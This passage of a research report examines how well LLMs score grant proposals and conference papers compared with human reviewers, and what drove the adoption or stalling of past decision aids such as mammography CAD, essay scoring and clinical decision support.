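If both count as first uses, there were two in about 60 funder-years, or 3% a year. If neither counts, the record is zero out of five, and Laplace's rule gives a 14% chance over 12 years, or a little over 1% a year. So 1% to 3% a year is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a named national funder adopts any one reform of its decision rule, before adjusting for what is different about AI.

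## How good are AI judgements of research?

The strongest LLMs now rank machine learning papers about as well as a single human reviewer, but this is a low bar because two reviewers of the same paper agree only weakly. On grant applications, the main test used older and smaller models, which did slightly worse than individual reviewers. AI scores work better for ranking papers than as a pass mark, because a new version of a model can pass far fewer papers than the old one. Nobody has yet measured whether AI screening leads funders to better research.

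### How far human reviewers agree

In the NeurIPS 2021 experiment described earlier, two committees disagreed on 23% of the decisions, and each accepted a little under a quarter of the papers. Out of 1,000 papers, each committee would therefore accept about 230, and they would disagree on about the same number. About half of the papers each committee accepted, or roughly 115, would have been rejected by the other.

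A similar experiment at the same conference in 2014 found that 43% of accepted papers would be accepted again, according to *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020). The paper also simulated repeat decisions at ICLR and estimated that the share there fell from 75% in 2017 to 66% in 2020. More recent simulations in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* suggest that the decline continued, and that ICLR would have rejected one in eight of the best 10% of papers in 2023 and one in four in 2027.

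Individual reviewers agree even less than committees do. Guo's *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) found that, across 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, one reviewer's rating had a correlation of just 0.20 with the mean of the other two. Grant reviewers agree no more closely. Yusuf cites a correlation of 0.2 across about 4,000 British social science proposals. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 NIH applications and found that two reviewers of the same application agreed no more than reviewers of different ones. NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the reviewers were trying to distinguish between good applications. Panels that can fund only one applicant in ten face much the same task.

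Human scores are also a weak guide to later results. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence found no correlation between reviewers' scores and citations among papers accepted in the 2014 experiment. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that a score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations. When Ferric Fang and colleagues re-analysed the grants with the best scores, the scores hardly distinguished productive projects from unproductive ones. The three studies show that reviewers have trouble predicting which good submissions will do best, but they understate how well reviewers spot hopeless work because they cover only work that was accepted or funded.

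### LLM scores for 2,267 UK grant applications

Yusuf and six colleagues, led by Mike Thelwall, compared LLM scores with human ones on applications to four open UKRI calls from 2023. The engineering council that funds CRANE (EPSRC) ran two of the calls, and its social science counterpart (ESRC) ran the other two. UKRI kept the applications on an offline system to protect confidentiality, so the team could use only modest-sized open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It tried four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and one model each from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. The team gave the models only the "vision" and "approach" sections, although UKRI's criteria also covered the applicants' team and the budget.

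LLM scores vary from run to run, so the team requested most scores ten times, using two sets of instructions and five wordings of the request, and averaged the results. Averaging also separates proposals that would otherwise tie. A proposal scored 4 four times and 5 once averages 4.2, which puts it above one scored 4 every time.

The models' scores were still poor in absolute terms. In the first EPSRC call, human reviewers gave an average of 4.37 out of 6, with a standard deviation of 0.82. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, gave an average of 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29, so it rated nearly everything as fairly good. The team therefore compared only how people and models ranked the proposals. The table gives average rank correlations over the four calls.

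| Comparison | Reviewers | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| One person with another | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B with one person | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 27B with the group's average | 0.26 | 0.17 |

Gemma came close to matching an individual reviewer. The gap was smallest in one of the ESRC calls (0.17 against 0.19) and widest in one of the EPSRC calls (0.20 against 0.30). Gemma did much worse than panel members, but that comparison is not quite fair. Panel members read the reviewers' scores and comments before scoring, and Gemma was given neither. Reading them would make the panel's scores more alike. Panel members also scored only shortlisted proposals, which are harder to tell apart.

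Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, and by late 2026 it was far behind the strongest models. Guo tested some of the stronger models on ICLR 2027 papers before the conference made its decisions. On 99 papers, the scores from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.44 with the mean score of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third human. On 119 papers, the correlations were 0.31 and 0.32 for two of OpenAI's GPT-6 models and 0.14 for the third human. The samples are small, and the uncertainty range for each gap just includes zero. The tests also used papers, and better models might bring less improvement on proposals, which describe work that nobody has done yet.

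LLMs don't always judge research better when they read more of it. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, had LLMs score 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.33 with the experts' when it read only the title and summary, and 0.24 when it read the full application. On conference papers, Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, also got better results from abstracts alone than from summaries of the full text. Models like these may be responding more to how well the research is pitched than to how good the plan is.

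### What a weak correlation allows in triage

Yusuf and colleagues calculate from their correlations that, given two proposals, picking the one Gemma ranked higher would agree with the reviewers' average 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. That is too inaccurate for choosing which proposals to fund. Removing the weakest applications is a different task, because a screen can misjudge most proposals and still rarely put a very good one at the bottom.

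The table shows how many of the 100 best proposals in a batch of 1,000 a screen would reject, assuming that the reviewers' average is the true score and that scores are normally distributed. Gemma's correlation with that average was 0.26. The column for one human reviewer uses 0.34, which is roughly the correlation expected between one reviewer and the average of three if individual reviewers correlate at 0.24. The last column uses 0.44, the correlation Claude Opus 5.5 reached on papers.

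| Share rejected | By lot | Screen at 0.26 | One human reviewer, 0.34 | Screen at 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Lowest 20% | 20 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Lowest 50% | 50 | 32 | 27 | 20 |

A screen as accurate as Gemma that removed the lowest tenth of proposals would lose about 4 of the best 100, and people checking the rejections could rescue some of them. If it removed half, as CRANE did, it would lose about a third of the best proposals, and even the screen at 0.44 would lose a fifth. The size of the cut matters more than the choice of model. A single human reviewer would do only a little better than Gemma, so funders that already let one person reject applications run a similar risk.

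*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) provides some direct evidence from 300 ICLR submissions with known decisions. The conference had rejected papers in the fifth that AI scored lowest far more often than the rest, and had chosen none of them for talks, which it reserves for top papers. This supports using AI cautiously to screen submissions, at least in fields where models have been trained on many papers.

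Yusuf and colleagues suggest using LLMs to triage proposals, as "la Caixa" does, to replace one of several reviewers, or to flag proposals on which the reviewers may all be wrong. They also raise the possibility of letting AI decide alone on emergency funding or on grants too small to justify the experts' time. That would be level 5 of the five-level scale.

### Scoring the same paper twice

An LLM can give the same paper different scores when it reviews it more than once. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a study in which Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had LLMs review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. The most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, gave 56.5% of the papers the same score all ten times. Two other OpenAI models did so for about a third of the papers.

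Requiring ten identical scores is a strict test, though. A model that gave each paper its usual score 94.5% of the time would pass for only 57% of papers. All ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compared two ratings of each paper by the same model. The ratings differed in 5% to 6% of cases for the two most consistent models, which gave ratings without written reviews, and in 10% to 38% of cases for the other set-ups.

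Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had models review the same paper ten times. The standard deviation of the ratings was about half a point for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 1.24 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A funder can reduce this variation cheaply by averaging several runs.

Averaging runs does not remove differences between versions of a model. Guo gave the same 183 randomly chosen ICLR 2027 submissions to two versions of Claude Opus released seven months apart. The February 2026 version rated 62% worth accepting, and the September version rated 10% worth accepting. Two Gemini models showed a similar drop, from 68% to 15% on 60 papers. No paper moved up in either comparison. In a smaller test, telling the two Opus versions that ICLR accepts about 30% of papers did not close the gap.

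The two Opus versions still ranked papers in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.73, but the later one mainly raised more objections. After another LLM had rewritten the reviews in neutral language, the newer version's reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and the older version's listed 12. A third LLM judged that the paper supported more than four in five of the weaknesses in each set. A model can therefore be right about most of the faults it lists and still give a verdict that depends on the model's release date. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Decisions*, also found that a model's verdicts did not consistently follow from its own comments, though their main results come from a small open-weight model.

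A funder that rejected every application scored below 3 would have to reset that threshold with each update to the AI model, and updates may come several times a year. Rejecting a fixed share of the lowest-ranked applications avoids much of the problem.

### Errors that reviewers share

Conferences and funders use several reviewers so that one person's mistake gets outvoted. This works only if reviewers make different mistakes. If eight reviewers make unrelated errors of similar size, averaging their scores cuts the error variance to an eighth of a single reviewer's. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3, the variance falls only to 39%, about what two or three independent reviewers would achieve.

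Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, found nearly this result with real models. On 1,404 submissions to machine learning conferences, a single LLM agreed with human reviewers as well as another human did. But eight LLMs from different companies together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 humans. The LLMs' errors were two to four times as correlated as the human reviewers' errors, and even their pooled reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that humans had raised. None of six remedies, including mixing models and discouraging conformity, restored independent judgement while improving the scores.

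Letting the LLMs debate didn't help either, because their judgements moved together and they kept their shared errors. Human reviewers can have the same problem. In the ICLR simulations, discussion that brought scores closer without adding information made the list of accepted papers worse.

### Inflated scores and manipulated ones

Older LLMs tended to rate papers higher than human reviewers did. In simulations by Baumann and colleagues, the average rating for a set of ICLR 2026 papers was 7.3 from a GPT model and 6.1 from a Claude model, against 4.3 from the human reviewers. If reviewers copy such scores, AI use will raise ratings. Giuseppe Russo Latona and colleagues found a small effect of this kind at ICLR 2024. When an AI-assisted review and a human review of the same paper gave different scores, the AI-assisted one was higher 53.4% of the time.

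In the randomised experiment at ICML 2026, allowing reviewers to use LLMs had almost no effect on scores. This is compatible with the ICLR finding, because ICLR reviewers chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have been more lenient anyway. ICML reviewers may also have kept their own ratings and used the LLM for the text of their reviews. Newer models could even lower scores, since the September version of Claude Opus passed far fewer papers than human reviewers did. Estimates of AI leniency can therefore become outdated as models change.

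Authors can also raise an AI's score without improving the science. Baumann and colleagues found that cosmetic rewriting added an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and Gal's *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) found the same weakness across disciplines. Human reviewers like good prose too, but a trick that works on one may not work on another, while a model can be swayed by the same trick in every paper it reads. This is a bigger concern for funders than for conferences, because nobody else reads an application once the AI has screened it out. However, Guo deleted authors' admissions of their work's limitations from 21 papers and found almost no change in the scores, so those authors lost very little by including them.

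*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) found that the LLMs it tested missed errors, inflated scores and described figures they had not been given. The author's identity made little difference to their reviews, but it may become harder to hide. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 28 of 60 ICLR 2026 papers from their titles alone, and named the correct first author in all 27 cases where it offered a name. This strengthens the earlier concern about models' memory affecting UKRI's planned trial on old applications.

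### Automate now, or evaluate first?

Baumann and colleagues argued in May 2026 that current AI systems should not write paper reviews. They said automated reviewing must preserve the diversity of reviewers' opinions and be hard for authors to game, and they presented evidence that current systems fail both conditions. In their data, AI scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. Even a system that met both conditions would leave open who is responsible for its mistakes. They accept AI for jobs that a person can check quickly, such as finding invented references.

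One reply is that human review is bad too, and that AI should be compared with the reviewers a conference actually gets. The first round of ICLR 2027 reviews had taken an estimated 188 working years by early November 2026, or roughly three hours for each of about 125,000 reviews. Most of the reviewers also had their own papers to finish. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) describes a paper that proposed AI help for overloaded reviewers and itself spent more than six months in review, partly because a reviewer had stopped responding.

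Baumann and colleagues answer that tired people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, while copies of a model make the same ones. Mueller's results support this, but the objection is much weaker when an AI review replaces one of three human reviews than when it replaces all three. It also applies more to scores than to comments, because an author can check a criticism and ignore it if it is wrong.

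King and Worthington compared AI reviews with strong human ones. They had Claude Opus 4.8 review 124 drafts from a Harvard service that pays experts well for careful reviews. A GPT model judged whether the AI or human reviews were better, and former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews were judged better on every criterion and contained about a third as many incorrect claims. To control for the judge's preference for AI prose, King and Worthington also tested human reviews rewritten in the AI's style.

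Heng Li objects that AI judges think like AI reviewers, and that editors who had not studied the drafts could not assess the reviews' scientific depth. Other comparisons of human and AI reviews have had mixed results. Human reports on 119 articles in the journal *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. But two editors at a cardiology journal, who did not know which reviews came from AI, preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

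The Harvard service also tells its reviewers to help the author, not to judge whether a paper meets a journal's standard. So the experiment is good evidence that AI can give authors useful feedback, but no evidence that it can decide what to publish. Turner makes the same distinction and wants an accountable editor to make the decision. This evidence supports adding AI comments to human reviews more than it supports replacing those reviews with AI scores.

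### The missing outcome data

Almost every study so far measures agreement with human reviewers, whose own judgements are an unreliable standard. Guo has registered predictions to test against ICLR 2027's decisions, due on 16 December 2026, but even perfect accuracy would show only that AI can predict a committee's decisions. Citations are a rough outside check. In Huang and Zhou's comparison, human scores tracked citations better than LLM scores did. Li found no study of how AI reviews affect a normal review cycle, in which authors must answer every point.

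The evidence gap is wider for funders, as nobody has compared the research from an AI-screened portfolio with the research from a conventional one. That comparison is difficult because rejected projects leave no results and funded ones take years to produce any.

A trial would also have to be large to show whether AI screening picks better projects. If 20% of conventionally chosen projects led to an important result and AI screening raised this to 25%, a trial would need about 1,100 funded projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The "la Caixa" Foundation funded 34 projects in its 2025 round, so at one round a year it would need more than 60 years. A national funder could fund enough projects in a few rounds, but would then have to wait for the projects to produce results. Any trial evidence that arrives before 2030 will probably concern costs, delays and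 agreement with panels.

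## Which factors predicted fast or stalled adoption?

Among the decision aids described so far, those that spread fast saved time or earned money for whoever had to adopt them, and they fitted into existing work. Strong evidence of accuracy was no more common among the fast cases than among the stalled ones. This comparison is based on only twelve cases, and trials of medical software support only part of it.

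### Twelve cases side by side

The table shows how many years passed from an aid's launch until more than half of its likely users had it. For plagiarism screening, the likely users are the publishers that eventually joined. Image checks and distributed peer review are missing because there is too little data on them.

| Case | Years to majority use | Who paid, and what adopters gained | Who could mandate it | Fit with existing work | Expert kept the final word | Proof of benefit | Visible harm to identifiable people |
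|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD for US mammograms | About 7 | Insurers; clinics earned a fee | Nobody | Good | Yes | Weak | No |
| Automated mortgage underwriting | About 5 | Lenders; they saved staff time | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, in effect | Good | Only on doubtful loans | Good | No |
| Essay scoring on the GMAT | 0 | ETS; it saved on readers | ETS | Good | Shared with the program | Agreement with readers only | No |
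| Plagiarism screening | 5 | Publishers; editors saved time | Each publisher | Good | Yes | Little, but editors can check each match | No |
| Reviewer matching at AI conferences | 3 | Conferences; organisers saved time | Organisers | Good | Yes | Weak | No |
| Formulas in clinical psychology | Not reached in 55 | No special payer; little gain | Nobody | Poor | Yes | Strong | No |
| MYCIN | Never reached the wards | Its research team; doctors would have lost time | Nobody | Poor | Yes | Good, on ten cases | No |
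| Abdominal pain program | Not reached | Health districts; doctors lost time | Nobody in practice | Poor | Yes | Good at first, poor elsewhere | No |
| Judges' risk scores | 5 at most, but influence faded | US states; judges gained little | Legislators and officials | Good | Yes | Weak | Yes |
| England's 2020 exam grades | 0, withdrawn within days | Government; no time saved | Government | Poor | No | Weak for individual students | Yes |
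| Citation formulas in national assessments | Never adopted in the UK, dropped in Italy | Governments; they stood to save on reviewers | Governments | Good | No | Weak | No |
| Grant lotteries | Not reached in 12 | Funders; negligible savings | Each funder's board | Good | Not on borderline proposals | Unproven | No |

The first five cases count as fast because most of the likely users had the aid within ten years and kept it. A factor that predicts speed should be common among those five and rare among the other seven.

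| Factor | Fast cases with it (of 5) | Other cases with it (of 7) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters gained time or money | 5 | 1 | 86 |
| Good fit with existing work | 5 | 3 | 57 |
| No visible harm to identifiable people | 5 | 5 | 29 |
| Somebody could mandate it | 4 | 4 | 23 |
| Expert kept the whole final word | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Good proof of benefit | 1 | 3 | −23 |

### Money, time and fit

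Who benefited from a tool predicted its adoption better than who paid for it. Governments paid for the exam algorithm and the judges' risk scores, but teachers and judges had no reason to want them. Citation formulas are the one exception, because they would have saved governments money and governments had the power to impose them, yet academic reviewers kept the job of judging research in the UK and got it back in Italy.

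Small fees per mammogram could make CAD profitable for a busy clinic, even though the software had not been shown to help. Installing it could cost a clinic more than $100,000, according to MD+DI's *Do Unproven CAD Tools Get the Benefit of Reimbursement?* (2010). A clinic would need about 14,000 mammograms to recover that from Medicare's $7 fee, but only 5,000 at the $20 that many private insurers paid.

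Paying for a technology does not always lead to its adoption, as the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Mammography and Beyond* (2001) pointed out before Medicare introduced its fee for computer-aided detection (CAD). Medicare had extra billing codes for CAD on both screening mammograms and diagnostic ones, which doctors order to investigate a symptom or a suspicious finding. By 2008, clinics used CAD on 74% of screening mammograms but only 50% of diagnostic ones, as *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* reports. The likely reason is that radiologists have less use for software that marks suspicious areas when they already know where to look.

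A good fit with existing work looks necessary for an aid to last or spread, but not sufficient. None of the four aids that fitted badly lasted or spread, but three that fitted well also stalled. One was a risk score that judges received with the case file, and another was the Volkswagen Foundation's lottery, which needed little more than a $50 bingo drum.

### Mandates, the final word and visible harm

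A mandate predicts a quick start much better than lasting use. ETS, Kentucky's legislature and the English government could each change a whole system with a single decision, but only ETS's change lasted without losing influence. No central authority could impose grant lotteries, so each board had to be persuaded separately.

Letting experts keep the final word did not speed adoption, because they could then ignore the aid, as psychologists and judges did. Removing the final word succeeded with GMAT readers and mortgage underwriters, who worked for the organisation that made the change and had little power to stop it. It failed with academics and with teachers' grades, where the people affected could put pressure on the government.

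Visible harm does little to explain slow uptake, since most of the stalled aids never hurt anyone, but it matters more for withdrawals. The exam algorithm was the only one of the twelve to collapse within days, and thousands of students could point to a university offer they had lost because of it. CAD also caused harm through unnecessary biopsies, but no patient could tell whether the software had caused hers.

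### Proof of accuracy

Three of the four aids with good evidence stalled. The fourth, automated underwriting, was already used to assess most of the loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought when Freddie Mac's economists published their comparison in 2002. MYCIN and the abdominal pain program were handicapped by the typing they required, so these cases don't show that evidence slows adoption. But the two programs' good results were not enough to overcome that handicap.

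Evidence has more influence when an institution requires it before adopting a change. England is delaying AI-aided breast screening until it has trial results, and its funding council kept reviewers after a disappointing pilot of citation metrics. But none of the twelve cases shows good evidence leading to rapid adoption by itself.

### Which features made medical software work?

Researchers have run many randomised trials of clinical decision support, software that advises health workers about a particular patient. The trials mostly measure whether practice improved, not whether hospitals went on to buy the software. But they cover far more cases than the table, and some test single features directly.

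The best-known review is by Kensaku Kawamoto and colleagues, *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (2005). It covered 70 trials, 68% of which found a significant improvement in practice, and checked 15 features that experts had recommended. Four of them independently predicted success:

- the advice appeared automatically as part of the clinician's normal work;
- it recommended an action instead of only giving an assessment;
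- it arrived when and where the clinician was making the decision;
- a computer generated it.

Of the 32 systems with all four features, 30 (94%) improved practice. Across all 71 comparisons in the review, 23 systems did not improve practice, so those lacking at least one feature improved it in 18 of 39 comparisons (46%).

A larger review weakened this result. Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013), in *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*, analysed 162 trials, 58% of which found an improvement. Neither automatic advice nor advice at the time of care predicted success. Advice inside an electronic record or ordering system was less likely to work than advice from a separate program, possibly because clinicians who see too many alerts stop reading them. In some studies, clinicians overrode as many as 96% of alerts.

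Roshanov and colleagues also argued that 23 failures were far too few to test 15 features. By the common rule of thumb of ten failures per feature, Kawamoto and colleagues would have needed about 460 trials.

In the larger review, the strongest predictor of success was requiring clinicians to give a reason for overriding the advice, which raised the odds about elevenfold (uncertainty range 2 to 64). Forcing clinicians to comply can also cause harm. In one trial, an alert about a dangerous drug combination stopped 57% of the orders, compared with 13% when pharmacists telephoned the prescriber. The researchers ended the trial early because the alert had inappropriately delayed treatment for four patients.

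Both reviews looked for features that successful systems had in common, but such features often occur together. Comparing the same kind of software with and without one feature isolates that feature's effect better. *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* (Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues, 2018) found 66 trials that made such comparisons. The table shows how their results bear on the earlier claims.

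| Feature | Earlier finding | Change in adherence to recommended practice in direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Advice appears automatically, not on request | Kawamoto: strongest predictor; Roshanov: no link | +22.2 points (three trials, low certainty) |
| Recommendation, not just an assessment | Kawamoto: predicts success | −0.4 points (one trial, moderate certainty) |
| Clinician must respond to the advice | Roshanov: requiring a reason is the strongest predictor | +0.1 points (low certainty) |

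Automatic advice is therefore the best supported of these features, which is consistent with the importance of fit in the twelve cases. But the evidence for it comes from only three trials, and Van de Velde and colleagues found that the features they studied made little or no difference to patients' health.

Kawamoto later co-wrote *The perils of meta-regression to identify clinical decision support system success factors* (2015), a case study of how meta-regression, which correlates features with results, can mislead. *Most published meta-regression analyses based on aggregate data suffer from methodological pitfalls* examined 81 meta-analyses that used the technique and found at least one of three serious errors in 57 of them.

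SPS's *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, a summary from a British health service, reports that a still larger review, covering 108 studies and 1.2 million participants, found small or moderate improvements from most systems. The review itself, by Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), linked some features to larger gains, but these did not explain the wide variation between trials.

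### Why health workers leave tools unused

A tool can fail because its advice is poor or because people don't use it, and most trials do not distinguish the two. *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada et al., 2022) found 443 otherwise suitable studies, of which only 55 reported how often clinicians used the software. In those 55, clinicians used it on average on 34% of the occasions when they could have. About 66% of clinicians had used it at least once, but clinicians responded to only 26% of individual prompts.

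Two of the features that Kouri and colleagues tested were associated with higher use. One was checking beforehand that the patient data the software needed were available and of good quality, and the other was addressing separate obstacles to the recommended treatment, such as its cost. Systems whose developers had tested the accuracy of the advice were, if anything, used less, although this result fell just short of statistical significance. A tested system isn't necessarily more accurate, but the result doesn't support the idea that better-validated tools get more use.

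Fit came up again in studies of hospital staff. In *Identifying barriers and facilitators to successful implementation of computerized clinical decision support*, Abell, Naicker and colleagues (2023) reviewed 44 studies. Fit with existing routines came up most often, in 19 of them, followed by usefulness in practice in 17 and trust in the data and evidence in 15. These counts do not show how strong each influence is.

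People's objections to a tool may also depend on how much control they feel they have over it. Liberati, Ruggiero and colleagues (2017), in *What hinders the uptake of computerized decision support systems in hospitals?*, interviewed 30 doctors, nurses, managers and IT staff at four Italian hospitals, two of which did not yet have decision support software. Clinicians who felt they had little control over the software feared that it would reduce their autonomy or be used against them in a lawsuit. Those who felt more in control complained about technical faults and awkward screens, which are easier to fix. An institution that surveys its experts before introducing a tool may therefore hear mostly about autonomy and miss the practical problems that come later.

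In *Beyond Adoption*, Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues (2017) argue that a technology's success depends on how barriers interact, though they consider lists of barriers a useful start. They followed six health and care technologies in more than 20 organisations for up to three years and judged the complexity of each in seven areas, including the technology, its users, the organisation and the wider rules. Programmes that were unpredictable in several areas at once rarely, if ever, became routine. They also cite a 2013 Norwegian audit, which found that 75% of hospitals had adopted remote consultations in principle but the participating specialties held fewer than 1% of their outpatient consultations that way. An adoption curve based on hospital announcements would therefore have greatly overstated actual use.

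### How far to trust the ranking

The twelve cases are a small sample, biased towards what somebody documented well: successes, scandals and tools built by researchers.

The two leading factors, a gain for adopters and fit with their work, are also hard to separate. Every aid that gave its adopters a gain also fitted their work, so it is unclear from these cases whether a gain would be enough without the fit. If gains had nothing to do with speed, a split as clean as 5 of 5 against 1 of 7 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The figure for fit is about 7%, which is unremarkable with six factors tested. These calculations assume that the labels are right, but anyone who assigns them already knows the outcomes. For example, formulas in psychology could count as a gain because they are often cheaper than a clinician's time. That change would reduce the gap for gains from 86 points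 to 71, still the largest of any factor.

The choice of starting date also affects which tools count as stalled. Measured from the first working system, credit scoring for mortgages and machine essay grading each took more than 30 years to catch on, so a similar table from 1990 would have listed both as stalled. Some of the aids now listed as stalled may also catch on after the kind of outside change that led to the adoption of those two.

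Removing CAD changes the ranking of the factors, because it is the only fast case in which nobody could mandate the aid. Somebody could mandate it in all four remaining fast cases, so the gap for mandates rises from 23 points to 43. Mandates then move from fourth place to third, ahead of the absence of visible harm. Gains and fit stay in the top two places, but the order of the factors below them is too unstable to use in a forecast.

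## Where does AI differ from the earlier decision aids?

The earlier aids spread fast when the people who had to adopt them gained time or money. AI offers reviewers the same kind of gain, and they can start using it without asking anyone. Both factors speed up reviewers' own use of AI, level 2 of the five-level scale, far more than official screening. Rising workloads, which AI helps to create, increase the demand for screening, but legal limits and applicants' objections slow its adoption.

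### Adoption without a purchase or permission

Installing CAD could cost a clinic more than $100,000, and only ETS could add a machine grader to its exams. A reviewer, however, can use a free chatbot even when LLMs are banned, as many ICML reviewers did.

People outside science have taken up generative AI in the same way. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, surveyed more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64, using questions modelled on a 1984 government survey about computers. In 1984, three years after IBM released its PC, 25% of workers used a computer for their job. In 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, 27% used generative AI for their job. At work and at home combined, generative AI spread faster than either the PC or the internet. Bick, Blandin and Deming suggest that cost may explain this, since a PC was expensive and the internet required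 a modem and a contract.

The team has continued the survey. The table draws on Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, and the companion series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*.

| Quarter | Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI at all | Employed adults who use it for work |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% |
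| April–June 2025 | 51.9% | 35.1% |
| October–December 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% |
| April–June 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% |

Overall AI use has grown by about ten percentage points a year. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* estimates that, on past trends, a technology released in 2022 would take roughly ten years to spread, but about 30% of Americans were using ChatGPT every week after two and a half years. Most of them use AI lightly. The 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* estimates that AI assisted only 1% to 7% of all work hours.

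Companies have adopted AI more slowly than their staff. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses Census Bureau data. Those firms employed 32% of workers. At around that time, about 41% of workers were using generative AI for their jobs. So even if everyone at the adopting firms used it, about 9% of workers would be using it at firms that reported no use. The two surveys use different questions, so the gap is approximate, but it resembles the one between reviewers who use LLMs and the conferences that ban them.

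### One cheap tool for every field

Before e-rater could score answers to a new essay question, people had to grade a few hundred of them. The "la Caixa" Foundation trained its algorithms on its own past applications. An LLM needs only a written instruction, so a small journal or research network with few past decisions can start using one at once, in any subject.

The running cost is also small. At AAAI's price of under a dollar per review, a funder could have 2,000 proposals reviewed ten times each for less than $20,000. Three human reviews per proposal, at three hours each, would take 18,000 hours, or about nine working years. The funder would still have to pay people to check the output and handle complaints, and those costs do not fall when the model gets cheaper.

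These features speed up levels 3 and 4, particularly at small organisations, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for reviewers' own use. AAAI shows that a conference can afford to review every paper with AI, though OpenAI donated the credits. An LLM can produce a review in any field, but that is little evidence that the review is accurate. Most of the accuracy tests used machine learning papers, and the main test on grant proposals covered only engineering and social science.

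### Trials that go out of date

An LLM can be out of use by the time the results of its trial appear. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes an experiment in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 language-processing conference that had accepted under 25% of its submissions. Four models accepted nearly every paper, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. When the article came out in October 2026, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6. In Guo's tests that autumn, the newer Claude model was stricter than human reviewers.

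This slows levels 3 and 4 at institutions that insist on evidence. The Open University's 12-month study for UKRI will probably outlast at least one version of every model it tests, so people who dislike the result can say that the models have changed. CAD's disappointing results on film mammograms held up in studies of newer, digital ones, which suggests caution about that argument. But the Swedish trial of a later generation of AI did find a benefit.

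A funder can avoid the problem by testing one open-weight model and continuing to use that exact version. But it would give up the improvements in later models, and some applicants would have better models than the one used to judge them.

### The workload AI creates

Unlike any of the earlier aids, LLMs give the people being judged an easier way to submit more work. According to the Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps, can produce a whole application using a researcher's publications, the call's criteria and past winning proposals. Geraint Rees of University College London says in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* that the marginal cost of an application "falls to zero".

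Making grant applications faster to write may not save anyone time. In a simple model, a funder offers 100 grants, and each researcher would spend up to 400 hours to be certain of getting one. If an application takes 40 hours, it is worth writing as long as the chance of success is at least one in ten, so the funder can expect about 1,000 applications. If AI cuts the time to 20 hours, a chance of one in twenty is enough, and the number of applications grows to about 2,000. Applicants together still spend 40,000 hours, but reviewers have twice as much to read.

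Ma (2026) argues similarly, in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, that the effort of writing a plausible paper used to filter out much unreliable work. AI lets one author write many more papers, but somebody still has to check each one. In October 2025 the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv began refusing survey articles that had not already passed peer review, because AI had made them so easy to write. Ma doubts that better AI alone will restore the balance between writing and checking. That seems right for checking whether a paper's results hold up, but less so for a first reading, which took AAAI's system less than a day for the whole conference.

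Verma notes that AAAI's submissions had roughly doubled in a year and its committee had tripled. Heavy workloads also came before machine grading at the GMAT and in Texas. Growth in submissions therefore probably speeds up levels 3 and 4, but institutions can cope in other ways. In July 2025, NIH limited each researcher to six applications a year, and UKRI plans to rely more on universities to hold down demand.

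### AI or tighter budgets?

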